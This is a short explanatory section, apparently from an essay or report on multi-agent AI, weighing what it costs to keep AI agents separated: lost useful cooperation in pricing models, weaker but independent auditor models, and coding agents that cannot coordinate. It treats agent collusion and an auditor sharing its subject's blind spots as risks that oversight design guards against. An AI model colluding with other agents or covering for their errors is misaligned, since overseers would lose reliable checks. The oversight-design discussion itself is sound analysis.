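### What separation costs

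Measures that keep agents apart also prevent some useful cooperation. RealPage's models can no longer use confidential data to estimate conditions in one city, even when this would help a landlord notice that demand had fallen and rents should fall too. The rules in *Institutional AI* had to allow for firms that may specialise in a good because they make it more cheaply, since a stricter detector could have led to fines for being efficient.

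Diversity has a drawback too, because a company may have to use a weaker model to get a different one. For auditing, the trade is often worthwhile. In the earlier bookkeeping example, an auditor that shared the bookkeeper's model left one entry in ten wrong and unreported. A weaker auditor that missed three errors in ten, independently of the bookkeeper's mistakes, would leave only three entries in 100 wrong and unreported.

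When agents have to build something together, the same separation mostly gets in their way. Ten coding agents that can't exchange messages may write parts that don't fit together, and there may be no competition among them to protect. A company could let those ten communicate freely and separate only the agent that reviews their code.
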